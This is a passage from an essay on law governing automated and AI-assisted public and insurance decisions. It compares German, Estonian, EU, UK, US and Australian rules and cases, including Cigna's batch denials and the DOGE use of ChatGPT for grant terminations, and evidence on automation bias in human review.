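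By 2025, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had recorded 55 algorithmic tools that public bodies used in administrative decision-making. In *public law litigation in the automated state*, it warns that automated decision-making may develop unlawfully without enough scrutiny by judges. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law on AI in the UK "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. Commentators still rely largely on older cases. Huq's argument, published in December 2026, rests on judgments about a school reorganisation, the reburial of Richard III and immigration decisions.

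### Where the rule does not apply

The rule protects discretion, so it doesn't help an applicant when the official has none. If a statute says that the office "must" pay everyone with an income below a certain sum and may pay no one else, a system that applies the figure strictly is doing what Parliament required. Someone whose income is just above the figure can't complain that the office refused to make an exception, however good her reason. An applicant below the figure is entitled to the money, which is a stronger claim than a right to a hearing.

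An office can't use a policy to avoid such an entitlement. In *Green v Daniels* (1977), a school-leaver in Tasmania applied for unemployment benefit, but the department had a policy of not paying school-leavers until the summer holidays were over. The High Court of Australia held that the statute set the conditions for the benefit, and the department could not use a general policy to turn away someone who might meet them. A hardship office that wrote an extra condition into its prompt would be making the same mistake, even if it added "unless there are exceptional circumstances".

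Many statutes fall between these positions. An official deciding whether someone is "in financial difficulty" has to exercise judgement, but if the statute says that everyone in difficulty must be paid, the official has no further choice. The woman would then argue that she is in difficulty within the meaning of the statute because her money is committed to a funeral, and she would not need to ask for an exception.

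English courts have also confined the rule to statutory powers. In *Sandiford* (2014), a British woman facing the death penalty in Indonesia challenged the government's blanket policy of not paying for legal representation abroad. The Supreme Court held that the rule against fettering did not apply, because the power to pay came from the Crown's prerogative and not from an Act of Parliament. The policy could therefore be absolute even though her life was at stake, whereas a council with a statutory discretion over a few hundred pounds must be willing to hear why its policy should not apply.

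## When the law allows decisions by category

English courts ask whether a public body with discretion was willing to hear reasons for an exception. Other bodies of law distinguish general rules from decisions about a person differently. In German law, the distinction depends on the kind of power an authority is using. In EU and UK data protection law, it depends on whether a human took part in the decision, and in American constitutional law, largely on the kind of fact in dispute. Some American health insurance rules go further and specify what evidence a decision about a patient must be based on.

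### Germany: no full automation of discretion

Germany added section 35a to its Administrative Procedure Act in 2017. The section, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, lets an authority fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment", meaning room to judge whether the facts satisfy a vague condition. The hardship statute uses the word "may", which gives the authority discretion, so under this rule a model could not decide application 412 alone, however well it interpreted the letter.

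In *Case 1* (Zußner and Wang, 2026), lawyers from several countries respond to the same hypothetical benefit refusal. According to the German response, the legislature did not trust automated systems to weigh competing factors or interpret ambiguous terms, and wanted full automation only where the facts lead to a single lawful outcome. *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026) reports only a few practical examples of full automation so far, such as broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration.

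Section 24 of the same Act is more directly relevant to the funeral. An authority that uses automatic equipment to issue decisions must consider facts that a person has stated and that matter to the individual case, even if the automatic process would not pick them up. If the hardship office's software took only the savings figure from the form, the office would need another way to consider the woman's last paragraph. The duty covers only facts that could affect the decision, so it wouldn't help her if the statute made the amount of savings decisive regardless of their purpose.

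The Act doesn't specify how such a fact should reach an official. German tax law is more detailed. A tax return leaves the automatic process if a risk management system flags it, staff pick it for a random check, or the taxpayer asks for this in a special section of the form. A person who knows her case is unusual benefits most from the last option, because she doesn't have to rely on software to detect this.

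Other protections are weaker than they appear. German courts don't require a hearing before an authority refuses an application. They reason that the applicant has no existing right to lose, though most legal writers disagree. An authority that issues large numbers of decisions may also omit its reasons when the circumstances don't require them. Lawyers read that exception narrowly, and Zußner and Wang's German contributors conclude that it would not excuse an unexplained refusal.

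### Is discretion the right dividing line?

Critics of section 35a object that discretion is a poor guide to which decisions a machine can make. A decision may depend on whether there is a "prevailing public interest". In German law that question can have one correct answer, which a court can review in full, so the authority has no discretion. Yet answering it takes the kind of weighing that the legislature wanted to keep from machines. In other cases, an authority formally has discretion but only one lawful option in practice, and software could handle these easily.

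Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer also treat cases as borderline when internal guidelines already limit how officials use their discretion. This exception could undermine the rule. If guidelines were enough to make a decision suitable for automation, the hardship office could fetter its own discretion by writing an absolute £1,000 limit, announce that no discretion remained, and automate the refusals.

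Another criticism is that the section excludes useful tools. Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, reports the objection that automation might help to analyse complex facts even where an authority has discretion. Covilla would allow AI in some discretionary decisions, particularly those that depend on correlations and predictions, subject to a duty of care, a duty to give reasons, and judicial review. That argument is stronger for choosing which food stalls to inspect, an example close to one of Covilla's own, than for deciding whether a bereaved mother deserves an exception.

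Section 35a also covers only full automation. German law places few restrictions on systems that recommend decisions to an official, so an office could avoid the section by having someone sign a list of the system's recommendations. Even a clear breach usually makes a decision unlawful but not void, and a court may disregard the breach if it did not affect the result.

More specific laws can depart from this rule, and some do. The parallel rules for tax and social welfare, which might well cover a hardship payment, allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 drops the ban on automating discretion but requires regular checks of the algorithms. Authorities must also offer advice and hearings with a person, whose contact details must be easy to find.

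The tax and welfare wording fits individual consideration better because it focuses on the case rather than the type of power. But someone or something has to spot the reason for involving an official. The blanket ban in section 35a has the advantage of not requiring this.

### Estonia's automatic logging permits

Estonia has no general statute of this kind. Separate laws authorise automated decisions in particular fields, and no general restriction applies (Nyman-Metcalf 2026, *Estonia*). The unemployment insurance fund, for example, began granting benefits automatically in October 2019 and refusing them automatically in February 2023.

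The limits have come from disputes over logging permits. Estonia's Environmental Board used software to approve these permits. It issued tens of thousands a year, some within seconds of the application. Opponents argued in a series of cases that AI can't exercise discretion. The Tallinn Administrative Court rejected one such challenge in December 2022. The Board maintained that its software was not AI and applied clear criteria set by officials. The court found that unclear cases could move to a full procedure involving humans.

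The Supreme Court took a stricter view in September 2023. A local association, Päraküla selts, had challenged four permits for clear-cutting in a core area of Estonia's "green network", which links natural habitats. The local plan set no specific conditions for protecting the area, so the Board had wide discretion, but nobody had programmed the software to consider the area's needs. According to ERR News' *Estonia's top court*, the court held the permits unlawful. An authority is responsible for the lawfulness of its automated decisions and for the accuracy and completeness of the data behind them. If the technology can't meet the legal requirements, a human has to take part.

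The court did not forbid automated discretion. Pilving, in *Requirements for electronic procedures in the recent case law*, summarises the result as allowing automation of standard discretionary decisions while leaving complex or atypical ones to an official. An Estonian authority has to ask whether its system can consider everything the law makes relevant in the case, while under German law the question would be what kind of power the authority was using. A capable language model would have a better chance of passing the Estonian test, but the authority would need evidence that it did.

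The ruling also means that a case cannot always be decided in isolation. According to Riigikohus' *Riigikohtu praktika ülevaade* (2023), the Supreme Court's summary of its rulings, the Board must check whether the network would survive the proposed felling together with other impacts. A clearing that would do little damage alone may cut a habitat in two if there are already nine others beside it. Other people's permits are then relevant, and software that kept every application separate would miss impacts that the law requires the Board to consider. Another clearing is relevant because of its location and effect, not because its owner applied on the same afternoon.

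An authority can also overlook the fact that makes a case unusual. *Follow-up activities of the audit "Forest Felling in Protected Areas"* (2025), by Estonia's National Audit Office, describes permits to fell forest that the state had chosen as replacement habitat for the capercaillie, a large grouse. The Environmental Board had helped to choose the sites and knew about the planned restrictions, but these were not yet official. Felling destroyed 17 hectares of the best replacement habitat, and the state had to protect 443 hectares elsewhere to compensate.

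The Board replied that its rules require a check for nature conservation restrictions, and that applications with restrictions go to a specialist. The auditors answered that the Board must also consider crucial information that is not yet in the database. They do not blame automation for the loss, but the problem is the same as in case 412, where the fact that should send the file to a person is missing from the field the office checks.

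A rigid form can exclude a case even earlier. When an Estonian named Tammer tried to renew a weapons permit, the police portal would not accept an application without a psychiatrist's certificate, which he couldn't get in time. Pilving reports that the Supreme Court excused his late application because authorities must accept incomplete applications and set a deadline for completing them. The majority did not find the portal's design unlawful, but according to a dissenting opinion, such portals should accept incomplete applications.

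Estonia's parliament may now write general rules on automated decisions. Nyman-Metcalf describes plans to add such rules to the Administrative Procedure Act, and in June 2026 a parliamentary committee was preparing the second reading of a bill amending that Act (Riigikogu, *PÕSK protokoll nr 171*, 2026).

### The European Union: when a score is the decision

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a right to good administration. An EU institution must hear a person before taking an individual measure that would harm them, and it must give reasons for its decisions. The article binds the EU's own bodies, so it would not directly help an applicant to a city council.

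Data protection law covers much more. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person has the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The article doesn't distinguish between decisions made under fixed rules and those that involve discretion, so a national law could authorise the hardship office to automate either.

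In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts, had given someone a poor score, and a lender then refused them a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number. If the court had accepted this, SCHUFA could have avoided Article 22 because it didn't refuse the loan, and the lender could have avoided it because a person signed the refusal.

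The same reasoning could apply to a model that writes "refuse" beside 1,000 names. If the official nearly always follows the list, the recommendation may already be the decision. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report the criticism that the court's approach replaces a fairly objective question, whether a human took part, with an uncertain one about how much influence the system had. An applicant might find that influence hard to prove. But an official could easily meet the older test by signing the decision, so the court's approach seems better for applicants, provided the office must disclose how often officials depart from the list.

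A later judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), gives people a right to an intelligible explanation of how a system used their data. The court suggested that a company could explain how different data about the person would have changed the result. When several cases share a prompt, such an explanation might be incomplete. The hardship office could truthfully tell the woman that she would have received the payment if she had £900 in savings, without mentioning that she would also have received it if the other cases in the prompt had been different.

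One line of authority would require more human review. In a 2020 judgment on the automated analysis of communications data for signs of terrorism, the Court of Justice required a person to re-examine each positive result individually before the authorities acted against anyone. Zußner and Wang's EU contributor applies this requirement to benefit refusals. Benefit refusals are very different from counter-terrorism, but the requirement would suit the hardship office, which could grant payments automatically and have an official re-examine every refusal.

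Covilla notes that the EU's AI Act neither regulates nor prohibits automated discretion as such. The Act classes systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk, which will bring duties such as human oversight once that part of the Act applies. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. The three grounds would remain, but a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could make it instead.

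### The United Kingdom: permission with safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. The new articles generally allow significant decisions by automated means alone, which Article 22 restricted, if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

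Stricter conditions apply to especially sensitive information, such as health data. An organisation that relies on it needs either the person's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a law or contract that calls for the decision. Many hardship applications include medical letters, so the office might be able to automate some files fairly freely and others only on these narrower grounds.

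The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and organisations must consider how far profiling produced the result. These rules should stop an office from avoiding the safeguards with a token signature, but they don't specify how much an official has to do.

Under these articles, an exception normally becomes possible only after a refusal. If the model wrongly refuses 30 people with good reason for an exception, and ten of them ask for human review, 20 people go without a payment even if the official corrects all ten decisions. The right to human intervention also doesn't require the official to depart from the limit, so the common-law rule against fettering still matters. Complying with the data protection safeguards wouldn't make an unlawful policy lawful.

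### The United States: hearings on individual facts

American law has long distinguished between making a rule and applying it to someone. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city charged landowners for paving a street according to how much each property had supposedly benefited. It accepted written objections but gave the owners no chance to argue in person. The Supreme Court held that they were entitled to a hearing. In *Bi-Metallic* (1915), a state board raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%, and the Court held that no owner was entitled to an individual hearing. Justice Holmes distinguished the earlier case because the landowners in it were "exceptionally affected, in each case upon individual grounds".

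On this approach, the number of people affected matters less than whether the answer depends on facts about each of them. The office could set a £1,000 savings limit without hearing every future applicant. But whether the woman's £1,400 is really available to her is a question about her alone, and handling 1,000 such questions in one afternoon does not turn them into a general rule.

*Heckler v. Campbell* (1983) shows how an agency can combine individual assessment with general rules. Carmen Campbell, a former hotel maid, applied for disability benefits because of a back condition and high blood pressure. Officials had to determine what work she could still do and whether enough jobs of that kind existed. Experts used to testify about jobs in each case, with inconsistent results. The agency replaced much of that testimony with a published table that combined physical ability, age, education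 and work experience. The Supreme Court approved, since the number of jobs of a given kind in the national economy doesn't vary from one claimant to the next.

The agency still had to determine Campbell's own abilities at a hearing, and claimants could present evidence that the table didn't fit them. That makes *Heckler* weak support for an absolute limit in a prompt. A hardship office could reasonably use a general rule to set what a family needs for food each week, but not to decide whether a particular family's savings are already committed. The agency had also adopted its table as a regulation after public comment, whereas applicants may never see a prompt.

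*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) governs how much procedure a person should get. Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing a questionnaire and medical reports, without first holding an oral hearing. The Supreme Court weighed his interest in the payments, the risk of error, the likely value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. It found the existing procedure sufficient, partly because he could have a full hearing later and recover any money owed.

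A simplified version of the test treats an extra safeguard as worthwhile if

(e₀ − e₁) × H > C,

where e₀ and e₁ are the chances of a wrongful refusal without and with the safeguard, H is the harm that such a refusal does, and C is the cost of the safeguard per case. Suppose that H is $500. An official who spends ten minutes on each file at $30 an hour costs $5, so her review has to prevent at least one wrongful refusal in every 100 cases. Moving from cached batches of 25 to separate cached prompts costs about 77 cents per 1,000 cases at the standard prices given earlier. It would pay for itself by preventing one wrongful refusal in about 650,000.

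The test, like average accuracy, counts mistakes but takes little account of who suffers them, so this is less decisive against batching than it looks. If separate prompts produce as many wrongful refusals as batches do, e₀ − e₁ is zero and the formula gives no reason to switch. The court also wrote that the risk of error should reflect "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", which doesn't help people whose claims depend on being an exception.

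These protections also apply only when a person stands to lose life, liberty or property. The Supreme Court held in *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005) that a benefit is not protected property if officials may grant or refuse it at their discretion. An American applicant under a statute that says officials "may" grant a benefit could therefore have no constitutional right to a hearing. English law works almost in reverse, since the rule against fettering protects an applicant only because the office has discretion.

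The Constitution requires the most individual consideration in death penalty cases. In *Woodson*, described earlier, the controlling opinion objected that mandatory death sentences treated offenders as members of a "faceless, undifferentiated mass". In *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991), the Supreme Court refused to extend the requirement of individual consideration to a mandatory sentence of life without parole for possessing cocaine. It later struck down mandatory life without parole for offenders under 18 in *Miller v. Alabama* (2012). American law thus has no general constitutional right to individual treatment that a welfare applicant could easily rely on.

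### Health insurance and the patient's own circumstances

Newer rules on health insurance are more specific. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the main federal health insurance programme for older Americans. Since January 2024, a federal rule has required them to base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes, as well as the coverage criteria. In guidance issued that February, the federal agency in charge said that a plan doesn't meet this requirement if it uses an algorithm that bases the decision on a larger data set instead of the patient's own circumstances. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need nursing care, but it can't end the care because of the prediction alone.

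California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies similar principles to state-regulated health plans and insurers. An AI tool that helps review whether treatment is medically necessary must rely on the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances, and may not base its determination solely on a group data set. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny care for lack of medical necessity.

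Maryland followed with a law, in force since October 2025, that closely resembles California's. Since January 2026, Nebraska has prohibited insurers from denying care as medically unnecessary based solely on an algorithm. Texas goes further and bars automated systems from making such denials even in part. Arizona has required a medical director to review each of these denials individually since mid-2026, using independent medical judgement. These state laws generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, because federal law governs those plans.

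Someone required to use the patient's own record may still not read it carefully, and insurers' bulk denials have shown that a doctor can sign a decision that the record didn't influence. California's law at least addresses both problems.

### What these laws mean for a shared prompt

None of these laws mentions in-context batching, so the middle column of the table is partly inference.

| Law | Several people's cases in one prompt | Route to an exception |
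|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | Silent, though it bars full automation of discretion by any method | Silent |
| Germany, section 24 | Silent | Requires attention to relevant facts that the automatic process would miss |
| Estonia, *Päraküla* ruling | Silent, though some cases need joint consideration | Requires a human where the system can't meet the legal requirements |
| EU Charter, Article 41 | Silent | Requires a hearing before an EU body takes a harmful measure |
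| EU, Article 22 and *SCHUFA* | Silent | Generally requires human intervention and a chance to contest |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Silent | Requires the same, usually after the decision |
| US, *Londoner* and *Bi-Metallic* | Silent | Requires a hearing on individual facts, but not on a general rule |
| US, *Heckler* | Silent | Allows general rules where claimants can show that they don't fit |
| US, *Mathews* | Counts against it if separate prompts prevent errors cheaply | Depends on the balance of error, harm and cost |
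| US, *Woodson* | Hard to reconcile with it | Requires individual consideration before a death sentence |
| Medicare Advantage, California and Maryland | Probably forbid it if neighbours affect the result | Require use of the patient's own circumstances |
| Nebraska, Texas and Arizona | Silent | Limit the role of AI or require a doctor's review, but guarantee no exception |

The health insurance rules come closest to a ban. An insurer might reply that it gave the model each patient's full record, and that legislators who wrote about group data had population statistics in mind, not 24 other files in a prompt. California's law also forbids only sole reliance on group data. But if the same record leads to approval in one batch and denial in another, the patient's circumstances can't explain the difference, and the insurer would find it hard to claim that it had based the decision on them.

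A patient with a denial letter has almost no way to discover this. But California requires insurers to let the state inspect these tools, so a regulator could ask for the prompts and rerun a denied request separately.

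## Human approval of AI decisions in bulk

An official who approves a list of 1,000 recommendations has formally made 1,000 decisions, but she may not have considered each case. That depends on what she saw, how long she looked, and how hard it was to disagree. In the hardship office, she sees "refuse: savings above limit" for about five seconds. She may be able to check the savings figure, but she can't learn about the funeral from that line, however carefully she reads it. She can agree with one click, but to disagree she would have to open the file, write a reason and fall behind with the rest of the list.

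### Cigna's batches of denials

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how the American health insurer Cigna denied claims for routine tests and treatments. Cigna had drawn up a list of procedures and the diagnoses that justified each one. A system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", compared each claim with the list. If the procedure and diagnosis didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor, who signed the denial. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches without opening patients' files. According to a doctor who used to work there, a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

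According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One of them denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year. At the average speed this would have taken her about 40 hours, whereas spending five minutes on each claim would have taken more than 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

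One patient, Nick van Terheyden, had persistent bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed his doctor's suspicion that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though he would normally have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna then paid.

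The savings depended on nobody reviewing the claims closely. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor reviewing the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It expected to deny more than 17,800 additional claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, which was less than an ordinary review would have cost. Cigna also estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. It sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had cleared.

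Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system existed to speed up payment of correctly coded claims. In its answer to a lawsuit by people in its health plans, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. In the two sides' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim" before approving a denial, but it didn't mention the patient's medical record.

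The plaintiffs' plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Under the plans' plain language, it was not enough for an algorithm to decide and a medical director to push the button.

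This early ruling took the plaintiffs' account of the process as true, so it did not establish what the doctors actually did. The court also dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for the denied benefits, because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge PxDx because they did not rebut Cigna's evidence that their claims had never gone through it. The other three could still seek an order changing how Cigna handles claims without first proving that any particular denial was wrong. That comes close to a right to individual consideration, but it depends on what the plans promised.

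By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and two named plaintiffs remained. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties proposed to keep arguing until March 2027 about whether the case can proceed as a class action. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027.

### Predictions, spreadsheets and a chatbot

PxDx is a matching exercise that would work without any modern AI. Three other disputes involve quite different technology.

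UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, used a tool called nH Predict, which compares a patient with a database of earlier patients to predict how long the patient will need care after leaving hospital. In a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023, patients' families allege that the company cut off nursing care on the basis of these predictions and overrode the patients' own doctors. They also allege that it disciplined employees who strayed from the predicted length of stay. If so, a reviewer who disagreed with the tool could have lost her job. UnitedHealth says that the tool is only a guide and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025, the court dismissed several claims but let the breach of contract claims continue, partly because the plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

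The families also allege that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, about 0.18% of all denials were reversed on appeal, about 0.02% were upheld, and the other 99.8% were never tested. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%, but a low appeal rate is not evidence that most denials were right.

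Canada's immigration department built Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel, to process applications for visas and permits faster. It displays information from the department's main case system in a spreadsheet, so an officer can work through many applications without opening each one in that system. It also offers standard wording for refusals. The department says that Chinook contains no AI and that officers make every decision. Critics worry that officers see only extracts, and that the department did not keep officers' working spreadsheets, which makes it hard to reconstruct what an officer looked at.

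In *Haghshenas* (2023), an Iranian entrepreneur who had been refused a work permit argued that Chinook had made the decision. Canada's Federal Court found that an officer had made it. The judge accepted that AI had helped to assemble the material, which doesn't match the department's description of the tool. But the judge thought this made no difference, because the court had to decide whether the decision was reasonable in light of the record and the reasons.

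This approach protects an applicant if the reasons don't address her evidence, and the court has set aside other visa refusals on that ground. It offers less protection if an official uses a language model to write the reasons, because the model could write a different, plausible paragraph for each of 1,000 refusals and the official could approve them all without reading any.

The fourth case did involve a language model. In April 2025, the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US federal agency, terminated about 1,400 grants worth more than $100 million. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had pasted short descriptions of grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each one related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion. They asked for answers under 120 characters that began with "Yes" or "No". The termination letters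 carried the name of the agency's acting chairman, although DOGE staff had been central to choosing which grants to end.

In July 2025, a federal judge in New York temporarily blocked some of the terminations, finding that they probably violated the constitutional protection of free speech. In May 2026, the same court held the terminations unlawful because they discriminated against particular viewpoints and because DOGE had no authority to make them. More careful reading would not have fixed either problem. But the method made individual consideration almost impossible, because a short description can't represent a whole project and 120 characters leave little room to express doubt. The words "at all" also meant that even a slight connection counted as a "yes".

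| Case | Technology | Complaint about the human role | What courts have decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna's PxDx | List matching procedures to diagnoses | Doctors signed denials in batches without opening files | A doctor who only pushes the button doesn't satisfy the plan; no findings yet on what the doctors did |
| UnitedHealth's nH Predict | Statistical prediction from earlier patients | Staff had to follow the predictions | Contract claims may continue; no findings yet on the facts |
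| Canada's Chinook | Spreadsheet tool | Officers relied on extracts and standard wording | In *Haghshenas*, an officer decided, and the court reviewed the decision as usual |
| US humanities grants | ChatGPT | Staff relied on short answers about short descriptions | Terminations unlawful, because of viewpoint discrimination and lack of authority |

The most extreme example of officials approving cases without reading them involved the simplest software in the table. The sophistication of an office's model is therefore a poor indicator of whether its officials consider each case.

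### How much attention the law requires

Australian courts have looked more directly at how long a decision-maker spent on a decision. The leading case, the Federal Court of Australia's *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), involved no AI. The immigration minister had cancelled the visas of two men, Mr Carrascalao and Mr Taulahi. At 4:15 pm on 14 December 2016, a court overturned both decisions and ordered the men's immediate release. The minister's department wanted new decisions that evening so the men would stay in detention.

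Officials emailed about 370 pages on Carrascalao to the minister's office at 7:37 pm and about 330 pages on Taulahi at 7:43 pm. The minister cancelled Taulahi's visa again at 8:18 pm and Carrascalao's at 8:25 pm. The court allowed five minutes for printing and calculated that the minister had at most 30 minutes to consider Taulahi's case and 13 to consider Carrascalao's. He had not seen any drafts beforehand.

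The law required the minister to consider the merits of each case, which the court took to mean an "active intellectual process". Judges would not lightly find that a minister had failed to do this, so the men had to prove it with clear evidence, and the result would depend on the facts of each case. Here the timeline was enough, and the court upheld this ground of challenge for both men. In his signed statements of reasons, the minister repeatedly said he had "considered" and "noted" various matters, but the court said such words should not be mere formulae.

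At a minimum, he had to understand the department's summary of each case, decide whether he needed to look at the attachments, and review the reasons before signing them. He did not have to read all 700 pages. For Taulahi, the summary and reasons came to 22 pages, which a quick reader could finish in half an hour. The court was therefore requiring more than just enough time to read them.

The judges traced the idea of "proper, genuine and realistic consideration" to a 1987 case about officials who apply a policy without regard to the merits. The decision-maker in that case had to "be ready in a proper case to depart from any applicable policy". The time an official spends on a case is therefore also evidence of whether she followed the rule against fettering, because she can hardly be open to an exception if she has no time to find out whether there is a reason for one.

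Later cases suggest that there is no fixed minimum time. In 2019, Chetcuti argued before the Federal Court of Australia that the minister had spent no more than 11 minutes on the material before cancelling his visa. The minister's statement contained an error that, according to the reasoning reported by the Australian news site Crikey, he would probably have noticed and corrected if he had left himself enough time. The minister then made a new decision, which took about an hour. The Federal Court rejected the same complaint in *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration* (2020), although those reasons also contained errors.

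An official can also rely on someone else's summary of a case. In the High Court of Australia's *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024), the minister had read a 13-page summary and 15 pages of draft reasons, but none of the 213 pages of letters and other material behind them. AUSPUBLAW's *Departmental advice in ministerial decision making* describes how he circled his choices and signed where stickers told him to, 30 hours and 20 minutes after receiving the file. The High Court held that this was lawful. A minister may read only a summary if it is accurate and fully covers the essential content.

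That condition is the most useful part of the judgment for an office that uses an AI system. If a summary leaves out an important fact that the minister must consider, his not knowing about it doesn't make the decision lawful. So "refuse: savings above limit" would be an inadequate summary of application 412, even if the official studied it for an hour. A summary she could read in five seconds might be adequate if it said "£1,400 in savings, which the applicant says will pay for her son's funeral next week".

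It is uncertain how far this reasoning extends to software. The High Court relied on a long tradition of treating a department's knowledge as the minister's own, and a language model is not a civil servant. *Carrascalao* also concerned a power that only the minister could use, and the decisions kept people in detention, so a court might accept less attention to a small payment. Neither case binds courts outside Australia, but they suggest examining whether the official who approves decisions in bulk had the essential facts in front of her and time to think about them. Cigna's process, as ProPublica described it, would not meet either condition.

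### How often reviewers catch mistakes

An official who has the facts and enough time may still agree with a wrong recommendation. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much.

In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with advice from the model GPT-4o. All the doctors had training in AI. Half got advice without errors, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored about 85% on average and the second about 73%. The trial shows how much wrong advice can harm a trained reviewer's judgment. It had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

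Wilson and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington studied a task closer to screening applications. They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 kinds of job, with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without recommendations, people chose white and non-white candidates about equally often. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, people followed them up to about 90% of the time. The participants could see the candidates' details and were free to disagree, though they were not professional recruiters and nobody's job depended on their choices.

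People can also accept more AI errors when disagreeing takes extra work. Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Some only had to mark a suggestion as wrong, while others also had to supply the correct answer. Those who had to supply corrections were less engaged and accepted more of the wrong suggestions. An office that requires a written explanation for each departure from the model, but none for each agreement, may create the same problem.

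Evidence from real courts points the other way. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. These tools have had at most modest effects on judges' bail and sentencing decisions, and judges often override them. This may be because a judge is used to deciding alone, sees the defendant in person and receives only a risk score, while an official approving a list of AI decisions only has to confirm a finished decision. The tools studied are mostly simple statistical scores, so judges might respond differently to a fluent argument from a modern language model.

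Dyevre and Shahvaroughi represent the two kinds of judgment as

machine's prediction = f(X)

human's prediction = g(X, U, ε)

where X is the recorded information, U is relevant information that only the human has, and ε is noise, such as fatigue or an irrelevant impression. A reviewer can bring in new information only through U. If she sees nothing except the model's inputs and its verdict, U is empty. She may still notice that the model has misapplied the rule, but she can't discover a fact that it never received, and she adds her own noise. For the hardship office, U should include the letter itself if the model works only from a form.

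Frequent overrides therefore don't prove that review is good. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little evidence on when judges' overrides improve decisions and when they worsen them. Suppose 50 of the hardship office's 1,000 recommendations are wrong. An official who catches 40% of them corrects 20. If she also wrongly overturns 2% of the 950 correct recommendations, she adds 19 new mistakes. Her 39 overrides look like independent judgment, but they only reduce the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 49.

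Accurate systems make the official's task harder in one respect, because they give her little practice at disagreeing. If one recommendation in 50 is wrong, she will typically agree with dozens in a row before she meets a mistake. Sales warns of "judgmental atrophy", which could lead an official to hand over the decision without meaning to, and urges authorities to pay attention to how people and algorithms work together.

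### When a short look is enough

The best defence of bulk approval is that many cases don't need much thought. If an applicant has complete paperwork, an eviction notice and no savings, a careful official might grant a payment in 30 seconds. Spending five minutes on the file wouldn't help the applicant and would delay everyone behind him. Cigna makes a version of this argument when it says its doctors could work efficiently because the coverage policies already contained the medical evidence.

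AI triage could also free time for harder cases. An official who spends five minutes on each of 1,000 applications needs about 83 hours. If the model correctly identifies 800 clear cases and she spends 30 seconds on each, she can spend 23 minutes on each of the other 200 in the same total time. The applicants who most need individual consideration would then get more than four times as much of her attention.

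The argument is stronger for grants than for refusals. Canada's immigration department has a system, separate from Chinook, that uses data analysis to sort visa applications. It can automatically find straightforward applicants eligible, but it leaves refusals to officers. Wrongly finding someone eligible harms the government but doesn't deprive an applicant who had a good case. Cigna's system also approved matching claims automatically, but it sent mismatches to doctors who, according to former employees, did not examine them further.

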